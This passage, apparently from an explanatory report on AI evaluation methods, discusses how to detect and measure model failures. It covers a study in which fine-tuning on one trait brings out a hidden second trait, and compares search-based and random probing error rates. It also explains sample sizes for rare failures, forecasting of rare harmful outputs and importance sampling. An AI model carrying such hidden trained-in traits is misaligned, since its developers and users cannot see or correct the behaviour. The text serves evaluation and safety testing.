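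Across three characters and both models, the second trait appeared in 23% to 93% of answers after fine-tuning on the first. It did not appear in control models that had the same fine-tuning but had not been trained on the documents. After fine-tuning on similar but unrelated traits, such as explaining science like a teacher, the second trait appeared in at most 10% of answers. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune a model could therefore try several harmless fine-tuning tasks on both the original and the changed model, then compare the results. One of the models also showed the second trait in 45% to 56% of answers when instructed in a system prompt to show the first, so testing with varied prompts may reveal such damage with less compute.

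### How common is a failure?

A confirmed failure shows that damage exists, but not how often users will encounter it. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for errors in AI assistants that answer questions about meetings. A search that learned from earlier failures found errors on 7.1% of its questions, compared with 2.9% for random probing. The search was better for finding problems to fix, but reporting 7.1% as the error rate would have made the assistants look about 2.5 times as error-prone as random probing did. Even the 2.9% rate applies only to generated questions, and employees may ask different ones.

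A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the outcome depends on who searches, what instructions they have and how many rounds they get, and that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low.

Randomly sampling users' real questions lets evaluators estimate the failure rate, but it easily misses rare failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ.

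| True failure rate | Questions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A model that answers one question in 10,000 with gibberish has about a 90% chance of producing none on a test of 1,000 randomly chosen questions. If users ask it a million questions a day, about 100 of its answers each day will be gibberish.

Some methods try to estimate rare failures without such large samples. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer under repeated sampling. It measures how this probability grows between the top 1% and the top 0.1% of 1,000 prompts, then extrapolates to the most dangerous prompt in 100,000. The forecast is reliable only if this growth continues.

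Another approach, importance sampling, draws more of the cases that are likely to fail and then corrects for the oversampling. If the evaluator draws a question with probability b(x) and users ask it with probability u(x), each failure counts as u(x)/b(x). A failure on a question that the evaluator drew 20 times as often as users ask it would count as one-twentieth of a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) addresses a related problem, the probability of a rare answer to one fixed prompt, while *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often severe behavior occurs under a stated distribution of prompts. The questions Ko and colleagues found by searching can't be corrected this way, because they kept only the failures and did not define how often users would ask each question.
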